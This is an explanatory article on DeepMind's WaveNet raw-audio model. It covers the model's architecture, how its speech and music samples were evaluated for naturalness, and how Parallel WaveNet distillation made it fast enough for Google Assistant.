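# WaveNet: DeepMind's 2016 model for generating raw audio

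## How WaveNet generates a sound wave sample by sample

WaveNet is a neural network that generates sound by predicting a waveform one point at a time. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, published it in September 2016. The technical paper, *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016), describes the design and experiments. A blog post of the same title, published on 8 September, gives a plainer account (van den Oord and Dieleman, 2016). The main use was text-to-speech (TTS), in which a computer converts written text into spoken audio. Listeners rated WaveNet's English and Mandarin speech more natural than that of Google's best existing systems, and the same kind of network could also produce piano music.

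A computer stores sound as a list of numbers called samples, each measuring the sound wave's height at one instant. The 2016 WaveNet produced 16,000 samples for each second of audio, so a two-second sentence is a list of 32,000 numbers. Van den Oord and Dieleman explained that researchers had mostly avoided modelling samples directly because they come so fast and their patterns span such different lengths of time. One vibration of a woman's vocal cords lasts roughly 80 samples, a word lasts several thousand, and the pitch at the end of a sentence may depend on how the sentence began.

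### Speech synthesis in 2016

TTS systems of the time first used a text-analysis program to turn the written sentence into linguistic features, such as which speech sounds (phonemes) it contains, which syllables are stressed and where each word stands in its phrase. Two rival methods then converted those features into sound.

Concatenative synthesis joins short recorded fragments of one speaker's voice. Gonzalvo, Tazari and colleagues describe Google's version in *Recent Advances in Google Real-time HMM-driven Unit Selection Synthesizer*. Its basic fragment is the diphone, which runs from the middle of one phoneme to the middle of the next. The program picks the sequence of fragments with the lowest total of two costs. The target cost measures how badly a fragment fits the phoneme, stress and phrasing needed at that point in the sentence, and the join cost measures how rough the transition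 between neighbouring fragments would be.

Because every fragment is real speech, the result can sound excellent if the database holds the right fragments. When it does not, naturalness falls sharply, as Merritt, Putrycz and colleagues (2018) at Amazon noted in *Comprehensive evaluation of statistical speech waveform synthesis*. Each fragment also keeps the prosody (the rhythm, stress and pitch pattern) of its original recording, and *An Overview of Affective Speech Synthesis and Conversion* (2022) attributes audible breaks between fragments to that mismatch. Producing a different speaker, or the same speaker sounding angry, requires recording a new database.

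Parametric synthesis generates speech from a statistical model instead of stored recordings. The model predicts acoustic features, typically one set every 5 milliseconds, that describe the pitch of the voice, the filtering effect of the vocal tract and the amount of noise in the sound. A program called a vocoder then turns these features into a waveform. Zen, Agiomyrgiannakis and colleagues (2016) reported in *Fast, Compact, and High Quality LSTM-RNN Based Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesizers* that Google's concatenative system took up 1,500 to 3,500 times as much disk space as its parametric one. In their listening tests across 26 languages, people preferred the parametric system in 10 languages and the concatenative one in 13, with no clear preference in the other 3.

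People usually complain that parametric speech sounds muffled, buzzing or robotic (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis*). The vocoder causes much of this. According to Merritt and colleagues, vocoding lowers naturalness even without a statistical model, because a real recording already sounds worse after being converted to vocoder parameters and back. In an appendix to the WaveNet paper, van den Oord and colleagues list the assumptions behind conventional models of the waveform. These models treat speech as steady within a window of 20 to 30 milliseconds, although some consonants last less than 20. They also treat each sample as a weighted sum of earlier samples plus noise that follows a bell curve. Predicting acoustic features more accurately doesn't fix these problems. WaveNet predicts the samples directly, without a vocoder.

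### Predicting each sample from the ones before it

The method rests on one equation. If x is a waveform of T samples, then

p(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

The left side is the probability of the entire waveform. The right side multiplies the probabilities of each sample given all the samples before it. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any sequence of numbers. It replaces the impossible task of modelling 32,000 numbers jointly with a manageable one, repeated 32,000 times, of estimating how probable each possible value of the next sample is, given the sound so far. To generate sound, a program draws a value at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the waveform and runs the network again.

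WaveNet is an autoregressive model, meaning that it predicts each value from the values before it. Speech engineers had used simpler autoregressive models for decades. Linear predictive analysis, a standard tool of speech coding, models each sample as a weighted sum of earlier samples plus Gaussian noise. WaveNet replaces the weighted sum with a deep network and lets the probability distribution for each sample take any shape.

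WaveNet's immediate predecessors were two image models, PixelRNN and PixelCNN. In January 2016, *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) introduced both, applying the same equation to images by taking the pixels row by row from the top left corner. PixelRNN is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. PixelCNN uses convolutions, which are filters that slide over the data and combine the values in a fixed neighbourhood. PixelRNN made better predictions, but PixelCNN trained faster. WaveNet is essentially a one-dimensional PixelCNN. Faster training matters a lot for audio because the sequences are so long.

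Training is fast because the full recording already exists. The network can learn to predict sample 5,001 from the recorded samples up to 5,000, without first predicting sample 5,000 itself. The computer therefore works out all the predictions at once, and training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the samples that came next in the recording.

During generation, there is no recording to supply the earlier samples. Sample 5,001 depends on the value of sample 5,000, so the network must run and the program must draw that value before the next run can start. One second of speech therefore takes 16,000 runs, one after another. *Fast Wavenet Generation Algorithm* (2016) reduces the computation in each run by storing intermediate results, but the runs must still happen in order. DeepMind's *Parallel WaveNet* (2017) describes a different network that removes this requirement.

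### 256 possible values

Audio files usually store each sample as a 16-bit integer, which can take 65,536 values. Giving each value a probability at every step would be unwieldy, so van den Oord and colleagues reduced the possible values to 256. WaveNet's last layer, a softmax, turns 256 scores into 256 probabilities that add up to 1.

Treating the height of a wave as a choice among 256 separate values allows the predicted probabilities to form any shape, including one with two peaks. A bell curve has only one peak, so if the next sample could plausibly go either up or down, its peak falls in between, where the sample is unlikely to land. In their work on images, van den Oord and colleagues had already found that separate values were easier to learn than a continuous distribution and gave better results.

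Even spacing of the 256 levels would damage quiet sounds. WaveNet spaces them by μ-law companding, a technique from digital telephony for which the WaveNet paper cites ITU's *G.711* (1988), a standard of the International Telecommunication Union. With amplitude x on a scale from −1 to 1, the formula is

f(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256).

For a quiet sample with an amplitude of 0.01, the formula gives ln(3.55) / ln(256), or about 0.23, so a sound at 1% of full amplitude reaches 23% of the way up the new scale. A sound that stays between −0.01 and 0.01 would have only two or three levels with even spacing, but it has nearly 60 after companding. The steps become coarser for loud sounds (between five and six times coarser at the very top), where listeners notice the error less. Van den Oord and colleagues judged that speech treated this way sounded very similar to the original.

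### Causal and dilated convolutions

WaveNet uses causal convolutions, which combine only the values at the current position and earlier ones. With a filter of length 2, the output at position t is a weighted sum of the inputs at t and t − 1, and is used to predict sample t + 1. An ordinary convolution with a filter of length 3 combines the values at t − 1, t and t + 1, so its input would include the sample being predicted. A network trained this way would learn to copy that sample and would be useless for generation. In PixelCNN, the same restriction required a mask that sets some of the filter's weights to zero. For sound, shifting the output of an ordinary convolution by a few steps is enough.

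Causal convolutions are limited by their short receptive field, the stretch of past audio that can influence the next predicted sample. With filters of length 2, each extra layer lengthens the receptive field by only one sample.

A dilated convolution skips inputs at a fixed step. With a dilation of 8, for example, a filter of length 2 combines the input at t with the input at t − 8 and ignores the seven in between. Dilation is not limited to time series or to past inputs. Yu and Koltun (2015), in *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions*, used it to label every pixel of a photograph, with filters that extend in all directions. Pooling, the usual way to make each output depend on a wider range of inputs, shrinks the data. A dilated layer has as many outputs as inputs, which is necessary for a model that must produce every sample.

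WaveNet's layers are dilated causal convolutions, and the dilation doubles from one layer to the next. Suppose there are four layers, with dilations 1, 2, 4 and 8. An output of the first layer covers 2 samples. The second layer combines two such outputs, two steps apart, whose stretches lie exactly side by side, so it covers 4. The third layer covers 8 and the fourth 16. No sample falls through a gap, and *Fast and Accurate Entity Recognition with Iterated Dilated Convolutions* (2017), which applies the technique to text, attributes this to the first layer's dilation of 1. For filters of length 2 the receptive field is always 1 plus the sum of the dilations:

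| Layers | Dilations | Receptive field | At 16,000 samples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 16 samples | 1 ms |
| 10 | 1, 2, 4, … 512 | 1,024 samples | 64 ms |
| 30 | 1 to 512, three times over | 3,070 samples | about 192 ms |
| 30 | 1 in every layer | 31 samples | about 2 ms |

Thirty layers with dilation cover 3,070 samples, about a hundred times as many as thirty layers without it, for the same number of weights. Covering 3,070 samples without dilation would take 3,069 layers.

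Van den Oord and colleagues use the three-block arrangement as an example to explain the pattern, and the arithmetic here is an illustration. They report receptive fields of 240 milliseconds for the TTS network and about 300 for a network trained on many speakers. The 240 milliseconds equal 3,840 samples, which falls between three such blocks and four. The formula agrees with a later replication, *Do WaveNets Dream of Acoustic Waves?* (Hua, 2018), which used five blocks and reported 320 milliseconds. For five blocks, the formula gives 1 + 5 × 1,023 samples, or about 320 milliseconds.

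Although the equation makes each sample depend on all earlier ones, the network uses only about the last quarter of a second of audio, which is two or three phonemes. To extend this range, the paper proposes context stacks, smaller networks that process a longer stretch of audio and pass their results to the main network as an extra input.

### What happens inside a layer

Each layer applies two dilated causal convolutions to the same input and multiplies the results:

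z = tanh(W_f ∗ x) ⊙ σ(W_g ∗ x)

Here ∗ stands for convolution and ⊙ for element-by-element multiplication. The first half, the filter, produces values between −1 and 1. The second half, the gate, produces values between 0 and 1, which set the fraction of the filter's output that passes on.

This gated unit came from *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, where van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) used it to bring PixelCNN up to the level of PixelRNN. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the original PixelCNN needed 3.14 bits per colour value, PixelRNN 3.00 and the gated version 3.03 (lower is better). *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, attributes PixelRNN's earlier lead to its gates, but the 2016 paper gave them as only one possible reason. The gated model also removed a blind spot in PixelCNN's receptive field, so its better score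 doesn't isolate the effect of the gates. For sound, van den Oord and colleagues report that gating worked significantly better in early experiments than rectified linear units, the common alternative, but they give no figures.

Two kinds of shortcut connect the layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction to its input. A skip connection carries a layer's result straight to the final stage, which combines the results of all layers, whether they cover a short or long stretch of audio, into the 256 probabilities. Both shortcuts speed up training and allow much deeper networks.

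### Conditioning

The network described so far produces some plausible sound. Conditioning, which means giving the network extra inputs, makes it produce a particular one. If h is the extra input, each factor in the equation becomes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, h), and every layer feeds a learned multiple of h into both the filter and the gate.

With global conditioning, h stays the same for the whole recording, as when it identifies the speaker. Van den Oord and colleagues trained one network on 44 hours of English from 109 people. Along with the audio, they gave it a list of 109 numbers, with a 1 for the current speaker and a 0 for everyone else. Moving the 1 to another position changed the voice. The network also predicted held-out recordings better than one trained on a single speaker, which suggests that much of what it learned was common to all the voices.

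Local conditioning uses an input that changes over time, such as the current phoneme. The linguistic features come once every 5 milliseconds, or once every 80 audio samples, so a small extra network first converts them to the audio's sample rate. Repeating each value 80 times worked slightly worse.

### How raw is "raw audio"?

The paper's subtitle, "A Generative Model for Raw Audio", is accurate for WaveNet's output. The network generates the waveform directly, without a vocoder, and the researchers applied no post-processing.

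The text-to-speech version of WaveNet took in phoneme identities, syllable stress, positions within words and phrases, and the duration of each speech sound, as predicted by a separate neural network. The best version also received the pitch of the voice from another model. Without the pitch input, WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong words. Van den Oord and colleagues suggest this happened because WaveNet's 240-millisecond window was too short to capture the slow rise and fall of pitch over a sentence, while the separate pitch model, which ran at only 200 steps a second, could cover longer spans.

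Google's later paper *Tacotron* (2017) describes WaveNet as replacing only the acoustic model and vocoder, so it still depends on an existing system's text analysis for its inputs. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2017), also from Google, adds that producing those inputs takes considerable expertise and a good pronunciation dictionary. Poor inputs also make the speech worse. Amazon's WaveNet-type system took its pitch from a parametric model, and listeners rated it well below Amazon's improved form of concatenative synthesis when it had to spell out words. Merritt and colleagues attributed this mainly to the parametric model's poor pitch contour.

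Some writers call WaveNet a vocoder because of its role in later systems. The 2016 system turned linguistic features into sound in one step, and Tan and colleagues describe it as an acoustic model and a vocoder combined. Later systems gave it mel spectrograms, which chart how the energy in a sound is spread over pitch ranges from moment to moment, and used it only as a vocoder.

The network learned some of what engineers used to supply by hand. Hua trained small WaveNets on about an hour of speech from each of four speakers, with no text or pitch input. A linear formula could then recover the voice's pitch from the network's internal values, with a correlation of around 0.9 at best. The pitch signal first became strong near the seventh layer, where the receptive field reaches 128 samples. This is close to the length of two vibrations of the vocal cords, the minimum needed to measure pitch.

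WaveNet needed text to produce meaningful speech. When van den Oord and colleagues conditioned it only on the speaker's identity, it generated mostly word-like sounds that belong to no language, with an occasional real word. The samples have smooth, realistic intonation. They also contain breathing and mouth noises and reproduce the acoustics of the rooms where the speakers recorded.

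## How natural its speech and music sounded

In text-to-speech (TTS) research, naturalness is how much listeners think speech sounds like a person talking. It differs from intelligibility, which is whether listeners can make out the words, and speaker similarity, which is whether the voice resembles a particular person. A voice can be intelligible but flat and buzzing, or lifelike without resembling the person it should copy. The 2021 Blizzard Challenge, part of a recurring contest between TTS systems, tested all three separately. According to *DelightfulTTS* (2021), which describes Microsoft's entry, listeners rated how natural each sentence sounded, rated how closely the voice matched reference recordings, and typed out what they heard. Listeners in *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Pashto speech, are asked to judge naturalness "regardless of any content errors or mispronunciations".

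In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) call naturalness "underspecified" because impressions of it depend so much on the context and the listener. They also warn that people may rate a voice higher simply because they like the speaker.

### The 2016 listening tests

Van den Oord and colleagues measured naturalness in two ways. In the first, listeners rated one clip at a time as 1 (bad), 2 (poor), 3 (fair), 4 (good) or 5 (excellent). The average of these ratings is the mean opinion score (MOS). In the second, a paired preference test, listeners heard two systems speak the same sentence and picked the better version or said they had no preference.

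The researchers trained WaveNet on the recordings used for Google's text-to-speech voices, 24.6 hours of US English and 34.8 hours of Mandarin, each from one professional female speaker. They built the concatenative and parametric comparison systems from the same recordings and linguistic features, so differences in data can't explain the results. The tests used 100 sentences that were not in the training data. Paid native speakers rated the audio online without knowing which system had produced it, and eight of them judged each clip or pair. The researchers then discarded the ratings made without headphones, about 40% of the total. An English listener could rate at most 8 clips and a Mandarin listener up to 63, so the Mandarin scores may come from far fewer people.

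| Speech | US English MOS | Mandarin MOS |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.67 ± 0.098 | 3.79 ± 0.084 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 ± 0.137 | 3.47 ± 0.108 |
| WaveNet (with pitch input) | 4.21 ± 0.081 | 4.08 ± 0.085 |
| Human recording, 8-bit | 4.46 ± 0.067 | 4.25 ± 0.082 |
| Human recording, 16-bit | 4.55 ± 0.075 | 4.21 ± 0.071 |

### What "over 50%" means

Van den Oord and colleagues wrote in their blog post that WaveNet had reduced the gap with human performance by over 50%. The gap is the mean opinion score (MOS) of the 16-bit human recordings minus that of the best synthetic speech. In English, WaveNet reduced the gap by 51%, from 0.69 (4.55 − 3.86) with the best older system, which was concatenative, to 0.34 (4.55 − 4.21). In Mandarin, where the best older system was parametric, the gap fell by 69%, from 0.42 to 0.13.

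The percentages are calculated correctly but are much less certain than they look. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the margins in the table put the English reduction between about 35% and 67%, and the Mandarin reduction between about 45% and 93%. The Mandarin raters also scored the 8-bit human recordings slightly above the 16-bit ones, although the 8-bit version is the same speech with detail removed. The difference of 0.04 is well within the margins, so it is most likely noise, but it is almost a third of the remaining Mandarin gap.

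Using a percentage also means assuming that the step from "fair" to "good" is as large as the step from "good" to "excellent". Cooper and colleagues treat MOS ratings as ordinal, meaning that the ratings rank clips but don't measure the distance between them. It is safer to conclude that WaveNet clearly beat both older methods and, at least in English, clearly fell short of human recordings.

The paired tests avoid the problem of the scale. This table pits WaveNet against the better of the two older systems in each language:

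| Language | WaveNet's inputs | Preferred WaveNet | Preferred the older system | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | Linguistic features | 41.2% | 32.4% | 26.4% |
| US English | Linguistic features and pitch | 49.3% | 20.1% | 30.6% |
| Mandarin | Linguistic features | 23.3% | 25.0% | 51.8% |
| Mandarin | Linguistic features and pitch | 29.3% | 12.5% | 58.2% |

Listeners preferred WaveNet with the pitch input in both languages, by margins too large to plausibly be due to chance. But in Mandarin most judgements were "no preference", which the headline figure of closing 69% of the gap doesn't show. WaveNet won by more against the weaker older systems, beating parametric speech 82.0% to 7.6% in English and concatenative speech 55.9% to 7.6% in Mandarin.

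Although it generated the waveform directly, WaveNet without the pitch input only tied with the vocoder-based parametric system in Mandarin. Its individual speech sounds were natural, so the likely reason is the misplaced word stress caused by its short receptive field. When listeners compared the two versions directly, they preferred the one with pitch by 37.9% to 17.8% in English and 25.5% to 10.0% in Mandarin.

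### Tacotron 2

Google's Tacotron 2, described in December 2017 in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, replaced all the hand-built inputs with a mel spectrogram that one network predicts from the sentence's letters. The spectrogram has one frame for every 12.5 milliseconds of audio. For each frame, an attention mechanism weights the letters by their relevance to the next sound. A modified WaveNet then converts the spectrogram into a waveform. Nobody has to supply phonemes, durations or a pitch curve, but the text must already be spelled out, with "sixteen" in place of "16".

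The training data was again 24.6 hours of US English from one professional speaker. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53, against 4.58 for the recordings and 4.34 for a similarly updated WaveNet that still used linguistic features. The margins of error for Tacotron 2 and the recordings overlap. In a more sensitive paired test, raters compared Tacotron 2 directly with the recordings on a scale from −3 (much worse than the recording) to 3 (much better). The average was −0.27, a small but statistically significant preference for the human, which raters mostly attributed to occasional mispronunciations.

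The speech sounded less natural on harder text. Researchers tested Tacotron 2 on 100 difficult sentences and found mispronunciations in 6 and unnatural prosody, such as stress on the wrong word, in 23. On 37 news headlines, which differ from the training text, Tacotron 2 scored 4.15 and the WaveNet with linguistic features scored 4.14.

Two further experiments separate WaveNet's contribution from that of the spectrogram network. When the researchers replaced WaveNet with Griffin-Lim, a standard algorithm for turning spectrograms into sound, the MOS dropped from 4.51 to 3.94 (both versions used a more detailed, linear spectrogram). A WaveNet with only 12 layers and a receptive field of 10.5 milliseconds still produced high-quality audio. This supports the explanation of the stress errors, because a WaveNet whose input already contains the sentence's pitch and rhythm doesn't need much of the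 earlier audio. It still needs some, since quality fell significantly when the researchers removed dilation entirely.

MOS values from different tests aren't comparable, so the scores from 2016 and 2017 shouldn't be combined in one ranking. Google's concatenative system scored 3.86 in the first test and 4.17 in the second, while its parametric system fell from 3.67 to 3.49. A combined ranking would put the 2017 concatenative system almost level with the 2016 WaveNet, which had easily beaten the concatenative system when the same listeners heard both. The systems may have changed between the tests, but the second test also allowed half-point ratings, which the first did not. Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to compare systems within a single listening test.

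### Piano music

Music is a harder test of long-range structure than speech. In text-to-speech, the text determines what comes next, so the network only has to make it sound right. The piano network had no score, so it had to generate the notes as well as their sound.

Van den Oord and colleagues trained WaveNets on about 60 hours of solo piano from YouTube and on MagnaTagATune, about 200 hours of music in 29-second clips tagged by genre, instruments, tempo and mood. Feeding in the tags gave some control over the output. The researchers ran no listening test. In their own judgment, the samples were often harmonic and pleasing, but genre, instrumentation, volume and sound quality drifted from second to second, even when the receptive field covered several seconds. Hawthorne, Stasyuk and other Google researchers later judged the piano samples more harshly, writing in *Enabling Factorized Piano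 Music Modeling and Generation with the MAESTRO Dataset* (2018) that the audio sounded very realistic for a second or two but then "veered off into chaos".

Lengthening a network's receptive field proportionally increases the memory needed for training, because the network must train on excerpts at least as long as the field (Dieleman, van den Oord and Simonyan, *The challenge of realistic music generation*, 2018). Training is also biased towards short-range detail, because the most recent samples are by far the best guide to the next one. In an informal blind test, 28 people rated several networks out of five for sound quality and musicality. The type of network behind the 2016 piano samples, with a receptive field of 0.77 seconds, scored 3.82 for sound quality but only 2.89 for musicality. A network with a receptive field of 3 seconds, whose layers were much narrower so that it would fit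 in memory, scored lower on both (2.43 and 1.71).

Dieleman and colleagues had more success with layered models. They trained one network to compress the audio into a code with an eighth as many steps per second, and another to compress that code by the same factor. A WaveNet then learned to generate the second code, which the other networks turned back into sound. Each step of the second code stood for 64 audio samples, so the same WaveNet covered nearly 25 seconds. The best version scored 4.04 for musicality, with sound quality roughly unchanged at 3.71.

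In *Conditioning Deep Generative Raw Audio Models for Structured Automatic Music*, Manzelli, Thakkar and colleagues (2018) used a separate network to compose melodies, which a WaveNet then played in the sound of a cello. The WaveNet could also play a recognisable "Happy Birthday". Hawthorne and colleagues did the same for piano, where many notes sound at once, and obtained about a minute of coherent music. WaveNet reproduced the sound of an instrument well, but the composition had to come from another source, much as speech had required an external pitch model.

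NSynth, which Google Brain and DeepMind released in April 2017, generated single notes rather than compositions. *Neural Audio Synthesis of Musical Notes with WaveNet Autoencoders* (Engel, Resnick and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset of 306,043 four-second notes from 1,006 instruments. One network summarised each note as 16 numbers for every 32 milliseconds, and a WaveNet rebuilt the sound from them. Mixing the numbers for two instruments, such as a flute and an organ, produced a new sound with qualities of both, unlike playing the two recordings together.

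### Naturalness in 2025 and 2026

MOS still separates good systems from bad ones, but it is less reliable for ranking the best. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) had 200 listeners rate 20 open TTS systems on material ranging from audiobooks to YouTube clips and children's speech. The systems scored between 1.98 and 3.41, and the margins of error of the next six systems overlapped with the leader's. Human recordings scored only 3.70, far below the 4.21 that WaveNet received in English in 2016. Since WaveNet did not sound more natural than real people, this is perhaps the clearest evidence that MOS results from different tests should not be compared directly.

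The best commercial systems are even closer together. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, analysed a paired test of four such systems with 15 votes on every pair. Each system won between 49% and 51% of the votes. When the researchers randomly split the 15 voters into two groups, the groups' majorities agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely above chance. On a collection of older speech with audible flaws, the majorities agreed 81% of the time.

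That test contained no human speech, so it can't show whether the systems sound human. In *The State Of TTS* (2025), Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues asked American listeners whether single clips came from a person or a machine. Listeners judged real recordings of expressive, conversational speech to be human 71% of the time. The commercial systems PlayHT and ElevenLabs did about as well, at 71% and 70%, and the best open system reached 50%. A high quality rating doesn't guarantee that speech sounds human. Another open system, XTTS, was rated higher for quality than the human recordings in a side-by-side test, but listeners judged it to be human only 42% of the time.

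Differences reappear in other languages and in spontaneous speech. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large paired test in Indian languages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS won 70% of its comparisons and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS won 40%. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues used spontaneous speech from meetings and had listeners choose between a real clip and a synthetic version of the same words. A perfect imitation would fool them half the time. The best open system, Qwen3-TTS, fooled them 27% or 36% of the time, depending on how the researchers gave it the voice to copy, and no other system exceeded 9%. Only three people took part, so the exact figures mean little, but all three noticed that real speakers sped up and slowed down within a sentence, while the synthetic voices usually kept a steady pace.

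## How Parallel WaveNet made the method fast enough for Google's products

The 2016 WaveNet sounded better than Google's existing systems but was far too slow for a product that has to answer people in real time. In October 2017, Google Assistant began speaking with a much faster version. DeepMind made it faster through distillation, training a second network (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of a trained one (the teacher). The teacher was an ordinary WaveNet, and the student generated all the samples of a waveform at once.

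### How slow the original was

WaveNet was slow partly because of repeated work. In a block of ten layers with dilations from 1 to 512, one output of the top layer depends on two outputs of the layer below, four of the next and so on down to 512 of the bottom layer, for a total of 1,023 computations. A simple program does all of them for every sample, even though it has already done nearly all of them for earlier samples. *Fast Wavenet Generation Algorithm* avoids this by storing the earlier results in queues. For example, a layer with a dilation of 8 keeps its last eight inputs and uses the oldest for each new sample. This leaves ten new computations per sample and doesn't change the output.

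*Parallel WaveNet* reports that even with this caching, DeepMind's WaveNet generated only 172 samples a second on an Nvidia P100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). DeepMind had by then raised the sample rate to 24,000 a second, so one second of speech took about 140 seconds to generate. On the same chip, the student generated over 500,000 samples a second, more than 20 times faster than real time and about 2,900 times faster than the teacher.

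Van den Oord and Walters (2017), in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant*, gave a rounder public figure. They wrote that the new model was 1,000 times faster than the original and needed 50 milliseconds to generate each second of speech. The original must then have needed 50 seconds, which matches the 0.02 seconds of speech per second of computing reported in Android Authority's *Google Assistant now sounds more realistic thanks to DeepMind* (2017). DeepMind's later web page on WaveNet repeats the factor of 1,000 but puts early versions at "hours" per second of audio. The factor and the hours can't both describe the same early program, because going from even one hour to 50 milliseconds is a speed-up of 72,000 times. The hours probably refer to early programs without caching.

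Much of the remaining delay came from the software. Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis*, break down the time needed to generate a recording as

time = number of samples × Σ (computation + overhead),

where the sum runs over every operation the network performs for one sample. Merely launching an operation on a GPU takes 5 microseconds. WaveNet needs at least 60 operations in sequence, so launching alone limits it to about 3,300 samples a second before it does any arithmetic. Kalchbrenner and colleagues wrote a custom program that runs the entire generation as a single operation, and WaveNet reached 8,000 samples a second on a P100. Measured against that program, the student is about 60 times faster, not thousands. But 8,000 samples a second is still only a third of real time.

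### Turning noise into speech in one pass

The student is an inverse autoregressive flow. A flow is a reversible transformation that turns simple random noise into realistic data. First, a program draws one random number z for every sample of the future waveform, from a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. The student then computes each sample as

xₜ = zₜ · s(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) + μ(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

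The number μ shifts the noise value up or down, and the number s stretches or shrinks it. A network of dilated causal convolutions, much like WaveNet, computes both numbers from the earlier noise values, the usual linguistic features and pitch.

The student computes each sample from earlier noise instead of the earlier samples WaveNet needs. All the noise is available from the start, so the computer can generate the first and last words of a sentence at the same time.

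The samples still fit together because neighbouring samples share most of their noise inputs. The calculation for the second sample includes the first noise value, so if that value pushes the wave upwards, the second sample can continue the rise. In effect, the network has to infer what the earlier samples will be without seeing them, which can be much harder than reading them directly. *Parallel WaveNet* illustrates the difficulty with the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. An autoregressive model needs a receptive field of only two numbers to continue the series, while an inverse autoregressive flow needs one of at least k to get k terms right.

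DeepMind got better results by stacking up to four flows, with each flow after the first taking the previous flow's output as its input instead of noise. The student's layers had 64 hidden units, compared with 512 in the teacher's.

### Why the student needs a teacher

The student could in principle learn as WaveNet does, by making real recordings more probable, but it would be very slow. To find how probable the student considers a recording, a program must first recover the noise that would have produced it:

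zₜ = (xₜ − μ(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)) / s(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

Each noise value depends on the ones before it, so the program has to recover them in order. DeepMind trained for a million steps on 7,680-sample clips, each about a third of a second long. Recovering the noise this way would have required 7,680 consecutive runs of the network at every step. The flow generates quickly but trains slowly on recordings, the opposite of WaveNet.

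Distillation uses each network only for the operation it can do quickly. The student turns noise values, all known in advance, into a waveform in one pass. The teacher then computes, also in one pass, how probable each sample in that waveform is given the samples before it. Training uses these probabilities to adjust the student's weights and leaves the teacher unchanged.

*High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin, 2017) compares this arrangement to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates data and a second learns to tell it from real data. The two networks in a GAN compete and both keep changing, whereas the student here is trained to match a fixed teacher.

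### The loss, and why the most probable sound is silence

DeepMind called the technique probability density distillation. Its main loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's distribution P_S and the teacher's distribution P_T:

D_KL(P_S‖P_T) = H(P_S, P_T) − H(P_S).

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The first term, the cross-entropy, is the average of −ln P_T(x) over waveforms x that the student generates, so it is small when the teacher assigns them a high probability. The paper's expansion of this term drops the minus sign, which as written would train the student to generate waveforms to which the teacher assigns a low probability. The second term, the entropy, measures how varied the student's output is. For a logistic distribution with scale s, the entropy is ln s + 2, so a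 program can calculate this term directly from the values of s.

Minimising the cross-entropy alone is not enough, because the student would then produce whatever the teacher considers most probable. The paper's example is white noise, a steady hiss in which every sample is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Zero is the most probable value for each sample, so the most probable waveform is all zeros, or silence, whereas a real recording of white noise is never silent.

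The entropy term keeps the student from collapsing into silence. Suppose the student produces white noise with spread σ and the teacher's noise has a spread of 1. Apart from constants, the cross-entropy is σ²/2 per sample, which is smallest at σ = 0, or silence. Subtracting the entropy gives σ²/2 − ln σ, which is smallest at σ = 1, where the student's noise matches the teacher's. DeepMind saw the same problem with speech, where waveforms chosen only for their high probability were almost completely silent, even when the network had a sentence's linguistic features as input.

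The method also required changing the teacher's output. The original softmax over 256 values gives a probability for each value but no slope between them, so it doesn't show which way the student should move a sample. The new teacher describes each sample with a mixture of ten logistic curves, which has a slope everywhere.

### Three additional losses

Even the full divergence did not produce natural speech by itself, partly because quiet audio was enough to satisfy it. DeepMind added three more losses:

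- The power loss compares how much energy the student's speech and a human recording of the same sentence have in each frequency band. Without it, van den Oord and colleagues reported, the student whispered.
- The perceptual loss discourages mispronunciation. A separate network, trained to recognise speech sounds, processes both the student's audio and the human recording, and the loss measures how much its internal values differ.
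- The contrastive loss penalises audio that would be probable whatever the text. The teacher evaluates the same waveform twice, once with the correct linguistic features and once with randomly chosen ones. Training lowers the divergence in the first case and raises it, with a weight of 0.3, in the second.

To test these additions, DeepMind had listeners compare versions of the student with Google's concatenative system. The versions' MOS results were too close to separate them, so the researchers used paired tests:

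| Losses | Preferred the student | Preferred concatenative | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence and power | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Divergence, power and perceptual | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| All four | 65% | 9% | 26% |

The power loss was therefore essential, and the perceptual loss helped a little. The contrastive loss made no difference to listeners' preferences, but DeepMind kept it because it reduced background noise that most raters didn't notice.

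### Did the faster model sound as good?

The student and teacher both scored 4.41, with margins of error of 0.08 and 0.07, against 4.19 for the concatenative system. A student with a single flow scored only 4.21, so without stacked flows the student would have had almost no advantage over concatenative speech. The equal scores are good evidence that distillation caused little loss of quality, but they don't prove it caused none, because the researchers found MOS too coarse to distinguish versions of the student and the paper gives no paired test of student against teacher.

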